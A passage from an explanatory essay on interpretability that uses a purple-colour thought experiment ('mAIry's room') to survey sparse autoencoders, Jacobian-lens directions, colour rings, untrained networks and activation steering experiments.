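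The other side effect is on which features the SAE learns. An SAE for the toy layer could rebuild a purple flower from the purple and flower directions, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it also had a feature for purple flowers, with direction (−0.5, 0.87), it could rebuild the same activation exactly for a penalty of λ. When purple flowers are common, training therefore favours the combined feature, and the purple feature stays at zero for them. Barez and colleagues call this kind of failure absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over its direction. A researcher who relied on the "purple" feature to find purple inputs would then miss many of them.

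They also complain that some SAE features never activate, some duplicate others, and the dictionary changes when training starts from different random values. An SAE also doesn't label its features, so labelling them raises the same problems as labelling neurons.

### Directions for words the model might say

Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in the same work as their "Tell me about" experiments. It gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in each layer, based on how a small change in the activations there would affect the model's tendency to produce that token. It needs no examples of the concept.

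A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t passes through all the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that describes this effect: each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ. The J-lens averages these tables:

J(ℓ) = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

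The average is over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. It includes later positions because a model may represent purple well before it would output the word.

A model scores each token by multiplying the final residual stream with a fixed list of numbers u for that token. Following the effect back to layer ℓ gives the token's direction there:

v(purple) = J(ℓ)ᵀ u(purple)

The derivatives on a single prompt combine a general tendency to say "purple" with effects specific to how the concept is used in that prompt. For instance, when the question asks for purple's complementary colour, the concept of purple leads to the answer "yellow". Averaging the derivatives over several prompts keeps the part that recurs. Suppose that on three prompts the derivatives of the score for "purple" with respect to two neurons are (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.5). The average is (0.8,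 0), so the second neuron's effect, which depended on the prompt, cancels out.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) confirms that the averaged vector is still the direction of steepest increase. Among small changes of equal size, one along v(purple) raises the average score for "purple" the most.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) helps explain why such a crude average works in a network full of nonlinear steps by connecting it with the best possible linear readout. If activations followed a bell curve, the average slope of a function would equal the slope of the best-fitting straight line through it. For example, if a unit cuts negative totals to zero and its totals follow a bell curve centered on zero, its slope is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The average is 0.5, which is also the slope of the best-fitting line. Real activations don't follow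 a bell curve exactly, so the paper works out the resulting errors.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the correction and applies the final scoring step directly to a middle layer. The two methods largely agree near the output, but the J-lens gives readable words at earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't. The J-lens output is still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and some later readouts make no sense to people. The basic method also covers only concepts with a single-token name, so it has no separate direction for a shade whose name the model splits into several tokens.

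More important for a perceptual concept, the J-lens finds purple as something the model might say, but a model could use a colour to recognise a flower without being disposed to mention it. Anthropic's researchers found that a combination of 16 J-lens directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a direction from their "Tell me about" prompts, so the two methods find largely different things for the same word.

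### Do the directions work on new data?

The averaged colour directions carried over well from drawings to photographs, although Savietto and colleagues found them using a single shade of each colour. Other directions fail badly when circumstances change. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the extent of this failure by building a misleading pattern into the training data.

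One of their concepts was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In training, 95% of the singular subjects stood alone, as in "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones came with a relative clause, such as "that the father visits". The researchers then tested the directions on sentences where this pattern held less often or was reversed. The results below are for the tenth layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

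| Test sentences that follow the training pattern | Difference of means | Probe | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 56.6% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 84.5% |

A detector that responded only to the relative clause would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference of means has very similar scores, so it captured almost nothing about singular and plural. On the matched test alone, it would have looked like a good direction.

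CARE, their own method, learns one direction that all contexts share and a correction for each context, at right angles to the shared direction. It fits both at once, so differences between contexts don't have to end up in the shared direction. One of its two versions, with or without the correction, was the most accurate method in 28 of 30 comparisons across three concepts and four models. The shared direction for harmful requests also transferred to a new dataset, where it was 79.7% accurate in Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative.

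CARE doesn't always fix the direction. For harmful requests in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction's score fell to 44.5% when the pattern reversed, which is worse than guessing. CARE also needs to know which context each example comes from. To keep flowers from distorting a direction for purple, someone has to suspect that flowers are a problem and record which pictures contain them. The 95% pattern is also deliberately extreme, so the scores are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what usually happens.

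A direction can also detect a concept poorly and still affect the model. On the reversed test, the difference of means had 6.0% accuracy, but adding or removing it shifted GPT-2 between singular and plural verbs more effectively than CARE did. Karlekar and colleagues warn that shifting the model's output does not by itself make a direction a good representation of the concept.

### Colours may form a ring

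All these methods look for straight lines, along which a concept can only get weaker or stronger. Hue may not fit on a straight line, because going from red through yellow, green, blue and purple leads back to red.

Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in language models, with the activations for the days of the week in order around one circle and those for the months around another. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values. The researchers' interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months.

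Savietto and colleagues looked for the same structure in colour. They computed averaged directions for 100 hues spaced evenly around the colour wheel, which formed a closed ring. The ring was warped, with the hues that English speakers call green bunched together. The arrangement was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of 0.93 or more. The researchers leave open whether the bunching comes from the language model's words or from image processing.

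The ring also predicted the models' behaviour. When they had to choose which of several squares was closest in colour to a target, their confidence correlated more strongly with distances between the directions (0.78 to 0.84) than with distances on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). The two measures were about equally good at predicting which square a model would choose.

On a perfect ring, colors other than purple also register along the purple direction. A color's reading is the cosine of the angle between its hue and purple's. The purple of the toy example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.8), has a hue angle of about 291 degrees, so hot pink, at 330 degrees, reads 0.78 and pure blue, at 240, reads 0.62. Moving activations in a straight line across the ring also changes their strength. Halfway between red and blue, they are at half the ring's radius, where no pure hue lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared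 Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore develops ways to move activations along the curve instead.

An SAE handles a ring awkwardly. Two directions are enough to describe every point, but most points need both at once, which the penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE instead learns many overlapping directions, each for a short stretch of the ring, and they recover the whole ring by grouping features that point in similar directions. If so, a search for "the purple feature" could find a dozen, each for a different shade from violet to magenta. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) likewise cites evidence that an SAE's reconstruction quality depends on curvature.

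Purple may also have no direction of its own. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applied sparse coding, the older technique behind SAEs, to the colours of natural scenes. The directions it learned resembled the unique hues, which are the red, green, yellow and blue that people see as unmixed, and the model described intermediate hues by combining them. Purple, which looks both reddish and bluish, would then be a joint activation of red and blue. The study modelled colour statistics and human perception, not a trained vision-language model, but it gives a reason to check whether a purple direction is just the sum of the red and blue directions.

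### The case for neurons

Some researchers think the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features measured the wrong thing. Those comparisons used the output of a block of units, after the network had mixed and summed the units' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the units themselves.

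They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, again with singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones active and fixed all the others at their average activation. The score for such a set, called faithfulness, is

faithfulness = (effect with only the set active − effect with nothing active) / (effect in the full model − effect with nothing active)

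Here "effect" is how far the model favours the correct verb form, and "nothing active" means every neuron is at its average. If the full model favours the correct verb by 4 points, the set alone by 3.8 and the averaged network by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also checked that disabling the set removes the behaviour.

Using the units' own activations instead of the block's outputs made the necessary sets about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, which is close to the number of SAE features needed. Using neurons also avoids training a second network and leaves no reconstruction error, which in an SAE can hide part of what the model is doing.

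In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and they found neurons for each step. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron for saying a capital made the model answer with the state instead.

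This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron stands for one concept. Two hundred neurons can determine the choice between "is" and "are" while each also does unrelated work in other sentences. In the Dallas example, the researchers started with 257 neurons that had a large effect and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions to form the groups. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues say that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

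The two views are compatible, because each neuron adds a direction to the residual stream. A few hundred neurons, each of which partly represents something else, could add up to a clean purple direction. mAIry's node would then be what Armstrong called a pattern of activation before he simplified it. mAIry could produce it by setting all those neurons in the right proportions or by adding the single direction to the stream.

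## Does a network that has never met a colour have a unit for it?

In Armstrong's story, mAIry identifies its purple node before anything purple has activated it, so the node must already exist. A commenter on *mAIry's room* objected that it may not exist yet. In that case, mAIry could predict the pattern that purple will cause and form a claim about it in advance, but the claim would be incomplete because it refers to a missing node. One way to test the objection is to work out how training only on grey images affects a network's colour weights.

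### What grey images leave untrained

Take a unit in the first layer that reads the red, green and blue values of one pixel. Leaving out the bias, each training step changes its three weights by

change in weights = η × e × (R, G, B)

where η is the step size and e is the error signal, which is positive if a higher total would have reduced the network's error. In a grey image the three channels are equal, so (R, G, B) is (g, g, g) and every change is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). The three weights rise and fall together, and the differences between them stay as they were before training.

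Suppose unit A starts with random weights of (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), and training on grey images changes them to (0.4, −0.1, 0.2). Unit B starts at (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and ends at (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2). The table compares their totals for the toy example's purple and for a grey with the same mean brightness.

| Unit | Weights | Purple (0.7, 0.1, 0.8) | Grey (0.53, 0.53, 0.53) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
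| A before training | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| A after training | 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| B before training | −0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| B after training | −0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

Training changed how both units respond to brightness, but not the difference between each unit's responses to purple and grey. That difference comes entirely from the random starting weights, which happened to make unit A respond more to purple than to grey and unit B respond less. The same holds for a convolutional neuron, which has three such weights at every position in its patch.

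Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the images offsets this shrinkage only in the part of the weights that responds to brightness, so the part that separates colours keeps shrinking. If each step removes 0.01% of every weight, unit A's difference of 0.16 falls to 0.06 after 10,000 steps and to almost nothing after 100,000.

This is a special case of a known result. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, 2017) describes a "frozen subspace" of the weights, in which gradient descent does no learning. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) traces this subspace to directions in which the training inputs don't vary, and adds that these directions hardly affect the output if the starting weights are small. A network that starts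 with small weights and trains only on grey inputs would therefore be nearly colour-blind. *Minnorm training* (2018) tests a method that, like weight decay, removes these untrained weights, so the starting values no longer matter.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found something similar in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They calculated how slightly changing the network's 4,810 starting weights and biases would change their final values. Training preserved changes along about 3,000 directions almost exactly. These changes had virtually no effect on the network's answers for new digits, but they did affect its answers for random noise and for digits with inverted pixels. A purple flower is also unfamiliar to a network trained on grey images, so the network's response would depend partly on randomness in its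 starting values that training left in place.

### Random weights already respond to colour

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, measured colour responses in untrained networks by presenting 360 pure hues and comparing each unit's response with its response to black. Units with random weights responded to colour, and their preferred hues were those with every channel at either its maximum or zero: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. A channel that raises a unit's activation raises it most when the channel is at its maximum.

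If a first-layer unit's three weights are independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, the unit is equally likely to respond most to any of these six hues. About one such unit in six would respond most to magenta, which is at 300 degrees on the colour wheel, close to the toy example's purple at 291. A search of an untrained network would therefore find many units that respond to purple.

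After training on colour photographs, more units favoured green and magenta, and some came to favour hues between the extremes, such as an orange-red. When Harris and colleagues rotated every hue in the training images by 90 degrees, the orange-red preference moved by exactly 90 degrees, to green, so it must have come from the images.

They also looked for opponent units, whose response rises above their response to black for some hues and falls below it for others. Networks with ordinary random weights had none. That may partly reflect the test, because a unit that cuts negative totals to zero can't fall below its response to black if all the biases start at zero. In a more informative control, Harris and colleagues trained networks on images whose colour channels they had shuffled at random, so that red might appear as blue in one picture and green in the next. Most of the colour-opponent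 units disappeared, although units that contrast light and dark areas remained. A network apparently needs consistent colours in its training images to develop colour-opponent units.

Researchers disagree about whether untrained networks have units for more complex things. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, and tested it on pictures of faces, scrambled faces and other objects. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces, and they did so for new faces too. The first two layers had almost no such units.

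In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) found units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in all 36 trained networks they tested, but in none of the 20 untrained ones. Their result differs from that of Baek and colleagues partly because they used a stricter threshold. Baek and colleagues accepted a unit if its preference had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty required less than about 1 in 100 billion. With a threshold of roughly 3 in 1,000, Dipani and Ratan Murty also found some selective units in untrained networks, but the preferences didn't consistently carry over to new images.

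Counting selective units can mislead. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), 12.8% of the neurons in an untrained network's final convolutional layer passed a test for responding to the number of items in a picture. After training on object recognition, only 9.6% passed. The untrained neurons' response curves resembled those of monkey neurons only when the test used too few images. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports that the average responses of such units varied more before training than after.

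Colour is an easier case than faces or numbers. Unit A gives 0.43 for every pixel of that purple, in any picture, because its response depends on just three weights. Such responses certainly exist, but they may not be useful to the rest of the network.

### Responding to purple without being a sign of it

Unit A's weights add up to 0.5 after training, so it outputs 0.43 for a light grey of 0.86 as well as for the purple pixel. The later layers learned to use that number from grey images, so they would treat the purple pixel as light grey. Unit B outputs 0.13 for the purple pixel, as it would for a dark grey of 0.26.

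No grey pixel produces both numbers, so the combination could indicate purple, but the later layers can't learn this from grey images. As long as A and B have equal activations for every grey pixel, a later unit's weights on A and B change by equal amounts, so the difference between those weights stays at its random starting value, as it does in the first layer.

N, the purple unit of the toy example, was different because the network printed "purple" when N was active. Unit A would pass a search for neurons that respond more to purple than to grey, but it would fail the causal test. Clamping it to 0.43 would make the network treat a dark pixel as a lighter one, and wouldn't produce the word "purple" or anything else related to the colour.

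Ordinary trained networks also have units that respond selectively but are not especially important to performance. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) cites a 2018 finding that this was true of units strongly selective for one class of image.

### What if only purple is missing?

Mary's room is grey, but Armstrong says only that mAIry was brought up without purple, so it could have seen plenty of red, green and blue. Those colours vary all three channels separately, so training would no longer leave any direction in the first-layer weights frozen.

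A unit like N would still learn nothing. It stays off for pure red, green and blue and for every grey, and a unit's incoming weights don't change while it is off. If only purple can activate a unit and no purple ever appears, training on images can't give that unit its weights. They would have to come from chance, an engineer, or an earlier stage of training when something else still activated the unit. This is awkward for the thought experiment, which needs a node that detects purple well and has never been active.

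A pattern across several units is more plausible, because networks can combine things they have learned separately. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on large and small circles and triangles in red or blue. The models saw only some of the combinations and learned to produce the others. The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Raising all three probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.13 to 0.73, so steady progress on each attribute can look like a sudden new ability.

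But both colours had been in the training images, and theory suggests that this matters. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) show in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under standard training, a model can handle unseen combinations of concepts only if its activations are a sum of separate parts, one for each concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. The activation for a purple car would then be a purple part plus a car part. They found this structure to some degree in CLIP and two other families of vision models, and models with more of it handled new combinations better.

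*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that with such a structure, a model needs to see each value in just two combinations to handle all the rest. For purple, those could be a purple car and a purple flower, but mAIry has seen no purple objects. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that such tests recombine known parts, and that learning a new part is a further problem.

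*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) provides the best evidence for something like a unit that already exists but has to be switched on. At one stage of training, an image generator failed to produce a combination absent from its training data when researchers prompted it normally, but succeeded when they changed its internal activations directly or raised the colour value in the prompt above its usual strength. The network could already make the image, but ordinary prompts did not yet produce the right internal state.

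Purple might work like this if a network represents it as red and blue together, as the sparse-coding model of natural scenes did. A mAIry that knew red and blue would then have both components. None of these experiments tested that, because they combined a colour with a shape or another attribute, and purple would require two colours in the same place.

### What the first purple would change

Suppose mAIry has seen only grey, is still learning, and meets its first purple pixel. With a step size of 0.1 and an error signal of 1, unit A's weights change by 0.1 × (0.7, 0.1, 0.8), from (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) to (0.47, −0.09, 0.28). Unit A now outputs 0.54 for purple and 0.35 for the matching grey. The difference between the two outputs has grown from 0.16 to 0.19, the first time training has increased it. The response to grey has also risen, from 0.27 to 0.35, so learning about purple has disturbed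 what the unit had learned about brightness.

The later layers change too. With the same step size and error signal, a later unit's weight on A rises by 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043 and its weight on B by 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.013. These unequal changes are a first step towards treating the combination of A and B as a sign of purple. If nothing in mAIry's task penalises it for treating purple as grey, the error signal e is zero and the weights don't change.

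Armstrong expects the first purple flower to set off a series of weight changes. Experiments with networks trained on colour images only late suggest that the effect could be modest. *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), by Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues, first tested children in India who were born with cataracts and gained sight through surgery. They were significantly worse at recognising objects in grey pictures than in colour ones, whereas children with normal sight did equally well with both. The researchers suspected that newborns benefit from their poor colour vision because it forces them to learn to recognise things by brightness, a stage that the children who had surgery skipped.

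To test this, the researchers trained versions of AlexNet on grey and colour images in different orders. The network that started with grey images recognised objects well in both. A network trained only on colour images did poorly on grey ones, and a network trained on colour and then grey also did worse on them than the one that started with grey. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, the networks that started with grey learned to rely on brightness and changed little when colour was introduced, because this method already worked.

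In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) trained one network on blurred grey images for 100 passes through the dataset, then on sharp colour images for another 100. They trained a second network on sharp colour images throughout. The first network's first-layer filters remained less sensitive to colour than the second's, even after the 100 passes in colour. Disabling less than a quarter of these filters, starting with the least colour-sensitive, eliminated the first network's tendency to classify objects by shape. Disabling as many of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect.

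The blur makes it harder to tell how much of this is due to the missing colour, and training a network to name colours would have done more to make it use them. Still, if a network relies this much on brightness after 100 passes through a large set of colour images, seeing a single purple flower would probably change mAIry very little, unless it learns in unusually large steps.

If the weights were frozen, the flower would have no lasting effect on the network, because the next pixel replaces the activations of A and B. A transformer can still use a purple picture from earlier in the same conversation, but a new conversation starts from the same weights, without the picture.

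The commenter's objection is right about a mAIry that has seen only grey, if "the purple node" means a unit that the rest of the network uses as a sign of purple. Nothing in grey training would lead the network to form one. mAIry could still calculate from its weights that purple would produce 0.43 in A and 0.13 in B, and work out which weights would change as a result. But it would have to make those changes itself, many times over, before it had a purple node to switch on. Armstrong's other method, triggering the lowest units, doesn't require the node to exist.

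## What happens when researchers switch the unit on from outside?

Clamping N made the toy network print "purple", whereas clamping unit A, in the network trained only on grey images, would just make that network treat a dark pixel as a lighter one. Both units respond more to purple than to grey, but the later layers use them differently. To find out how a trained network uses a unit or a direction, researchers change its activation while the network runs and see how the output changes.

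### Changing an activation by hand

Suppose a layer has two numbers, h = (1, 2), and the purple direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The purple reading is then 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2.

| Operation | Calculation | New activations | New purple reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with strength 3 | h + 3v | (2.8, 4.4) | 5.2 |
| Clamping to 5 | h + (5 − 2.2)v | (2.68, 4.24) | 5.0 |
| Doubling | h + 2.2v | (2.32, 3.76) | 4.4 |
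| Ablation (removing the concept) | h − 2.2v | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 |

Steering, clamping and doubling give similar results for this input, but not for others. If the reading were already 5, steering would raise it to 8 and clamping would leave it at 5. If it were 0, doubling would leave it at 0. mAIry's node has never been active, so mAIry could not switch it on by multiplying its value and would have to add to the value or set it directly.

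Researchers can also swap one concept for another. In their colour experiments, Savietto and colleagues used

h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

where a is the direction of the old colour and b that of the new one. If a is the purple direction above and b = (0.8, −0.6) stands for yellow, then (1, 2) becomes (1.44, −1.08). The formula adds exactly as much yellow as it removes purple, so a faint colour stays faint. It also adds nothing where the old colour is absent. It could turn a red rose purple, but it couldn't put purple into activations that contain no red.

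The J-lens swap instead exchanges the amounts of purple and yellow. Here the purple reading is 2.2 and the yellow is −0.4, so the swap makes purple −0.4 and yellow 2.2, and the activations become (1.52, −1.64). J-lens directions usually overlap, so Anthropic's researchers first calculate how much of each direction is needed to reproduce the part of h that the two span, then exchange those amounts.

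### Where to intervene, and how strongly

The best layer for steering may not be the one where a concept is easiest to detect. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on pictures whose colours conflict with what the models have learned to expect. The researchers located the layers linked to how a model resolves this conflict, and found that steering worked better at earlier layers than at those. At the third layer of one model, steering with a difference of means improved the results by 3.4%, and steering with an SAE improved them by 3.8%. These gains are small but plausible, since more layers can act on an early change.

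McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, likewise took directions from an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and added them at layer 33, because that worked better. But adding a direction too early is risky because it may not yet have any meaning in the network, as the noisy J-lens readings in early layers suggest.

Researchers also have to choose the token positions at which to change the residual stream. Savietto and colleagues changed every position that came from the image. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, compared several options in a Qwen model that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. Adding a direction for autonomy while the model processed its prompt made it act on its own more often, but adding it only while the model wrote its response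 had no measurable effect. Yap concludes that whether this model asks or acts is determined before it starts writing.

That doesn't hold in general. McKenzie and colleagues pulled Llama off topic just by adding their directions at every token it generated. The Qwen model has an unusual design, in which most layers carry information forward in a running summary. Choosing a topic is also different from deciding whether to ask for help.

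Strength is the hardest setting to get right. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block of units reads it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. If the purple reading is 0.4 and the rest of the stream has a length of 2.2, rescaling the whole stream to a length of 1 leaves the rest with a length of 0.98. Steering with strength 3 reduces this to 0.54, and strength 30 reduces it to 0.07. At strength 30, the later layers receive little besides purple, which fits the repetitive or incoherent text that models produce under very strong steering.

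Yap's results show that the useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. Over 50 scenarios, the unsteered model asked the user for help 1.04 times on average and used its other tools 0.30 times. With the autonomy direction at strength 2, it asked 0.12 times and used other tools 2.10 times. Above strength 5, it stopped using tools. A direction for eagerness to use tools had less predictable effects. At strength 2, the share of scenarios without any tool use rose from 38% to 58%, but at strength 3 the model used tools more than three times as often as without steering.

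The right strength also differs between directions, so McKenzie and colleagues calibrated each SAE feature separately. They looked for the strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer scored an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance.

### Doors, trees and a famous bridge

Some of the clearest early results came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. A tree unit in a GAN helps draw a tree rather than detect one, because no picture exists yet when the unit becomes active.

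Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used Network Dissection on a GAN that draws churches and their surroundings. They found the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Setting these units to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures, and the network drew in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

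They also switched on the 20 units that best matched doors, at chosen places in the picture. They set each unit to the level it normally exceeds at only 1% of positions. Doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The later layers evidently combine the door units with information about the surroundings. A purple unit could likewise have no effect if the rest of the network's state is incompatible with purple.

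*GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, showed that some objects are harder to remove than others. Switching off 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. A finding from the 2020 study may explain this. A GAN that draws kitchens had a window unit but could also draw windows while that unit was inactive, so other units could probably do the same job.

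The best-known case in a language model is from May 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a feature in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model that became active for both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned the feature up, the model's answers focused on the bridge. The company let the public talk to this version for a day.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the experiment held the feature at ten times the highest activation Anthropic had observed. By Anthropic's own measure of how well a label fits, the typical text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of what the feature does at extreme values, but much weaker evidence of what it contributes to ordinary processing.

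### One neuron, or a third of them

Researchers can sometimes change a model's answer by adjusting a single neuron. Arora and colleagues found one such neuron, for saying a capital, in Llama 3.1 8B. It was automatically described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For each of 50 questions like the one about Dallas, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. For most questions, at least one multiplier changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

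This neuron affects the model's reasoning step from knowing the state to naming its capital, but it doesn't stand for Austin itself. The researchers chose it because it had the largest estimated effect in its group. Other concepts may have no neuron with as much influence.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, needed far more neurons and had less success. They gave 60 statements from a personality questionnaire to Llama 3 8B and asked which of five traits each was about. They then tried to change the model's answer from the correct trait to another by altering the 30% of neurons most selective for each. They raised the neurons for the new trait to the 99th percentile of their activations on statements about that trait, and lowered those for the correct trait to the 1st percentile of their activations on statements not about that trait.

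The researchers measured the effect in two ways. For some traits, the prediction of a probe on one layer's activations switched to the target trait in more than 80% of cases. The model's own answer switched in at most about 50% of cases, and it often moved to a trait the researchers hadn't targeted, usually extraversion. When they altered neurons in only one layer, the answer almost never moved to the target trait.

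Personality traits are more abstract than colours, but the gap between what a probe detects and what a model reports matters for colours too. If an engineer activated mAIry's purple units, a probe could register purple while mAIry kept reporting grey.

### Swapping the concept a model is about to name

The J-lens finds directions connected with what a model might say, so they should be effective for changing what it reports. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one trial, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the directions for soccer and rugby at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

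The researchers repeated this with 14 categories, choosing new items from outside the model's ten most likely answers. They also tried the concept vectors from the "Tell me about" prompts, after splitting each into a verbalizable part, which 16 J-lens directions could reproduce, and a remainder. They made all the changes the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials with the new item among the top five answers |
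|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| Verbalizable part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

The part of a concept vector outside the verbalizable directions makes up most of the vector but has almost no effect on this kind of report. The remaining 5% success also depended on the verbalizable directions. When the researchers held those directions at their original values at every layer, so that the rest of the vector could not influence them, the success rate fell to zero.

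The swaps also change conclusions that depend on a concept the model doesn't state. The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When researchers replace "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answers 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model computed the number of legs from the new animal, and that the effect wasn't simply due to the direction for "ant" containing some "6".

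A model can use the same direction to answer different questions. The researchers replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction as the model processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the new answer the model's top prediction. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that the J-lens misses.

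The swap has no effect on some of the model's processing. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read a question about the passage. The model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A similar swap for purple could change the colour that a model names without changing everything it does with the colour.

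### Making a model report a different colour

Savietto and colleagues' averaged colour directions worked well on photographs, and they also ran a stricter test with drawings of several coloured shapes. After a swap from a red square to a blue triangle, for example, the model had to report the blue triangle, stop reporting the red square, and keep its answer about a third shape the same. With averaged directions, this worked in 78.1% of trials for Qwen2.5-VL and 75.3% for Gemma 3, but only 35.9% for InternVL2.5.

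Colour seems to be easier to change than shape. When the researchers used averaged directions to change the shapes of objects in photographs, they succeeded in 19.7% of trials with Qwen, 25.8% with Gemma and 1.1% with InternVL. Qwen's results depended heavily on the original shape, with 86% success for stars and 1% for squares. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a plain drawn square is too unlike the squares in photographs, whereas colours look much the same in drawings and photographs.

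The questions in these tests were directly about the colour or the object, so the steering might only have made a particular answer more likely. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) therefore used questions that don't mention the property. For instance, the researchers steered a model towards pink on a picture of a yellow taxi and asked what was unusual about the picture. In another example, a model had concluded from the blur around a taxi that the taxi was moving. After the researchers removed the direction for "blurry", the model said that the taxi had stopped.

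This is better evidence that the model used the altered concept, because the answer depended on an inference from the blur, but it is a single example. When the researchers changed four properties at once, the model sometimes left some out of its answer, and small changes in the question affected the result.

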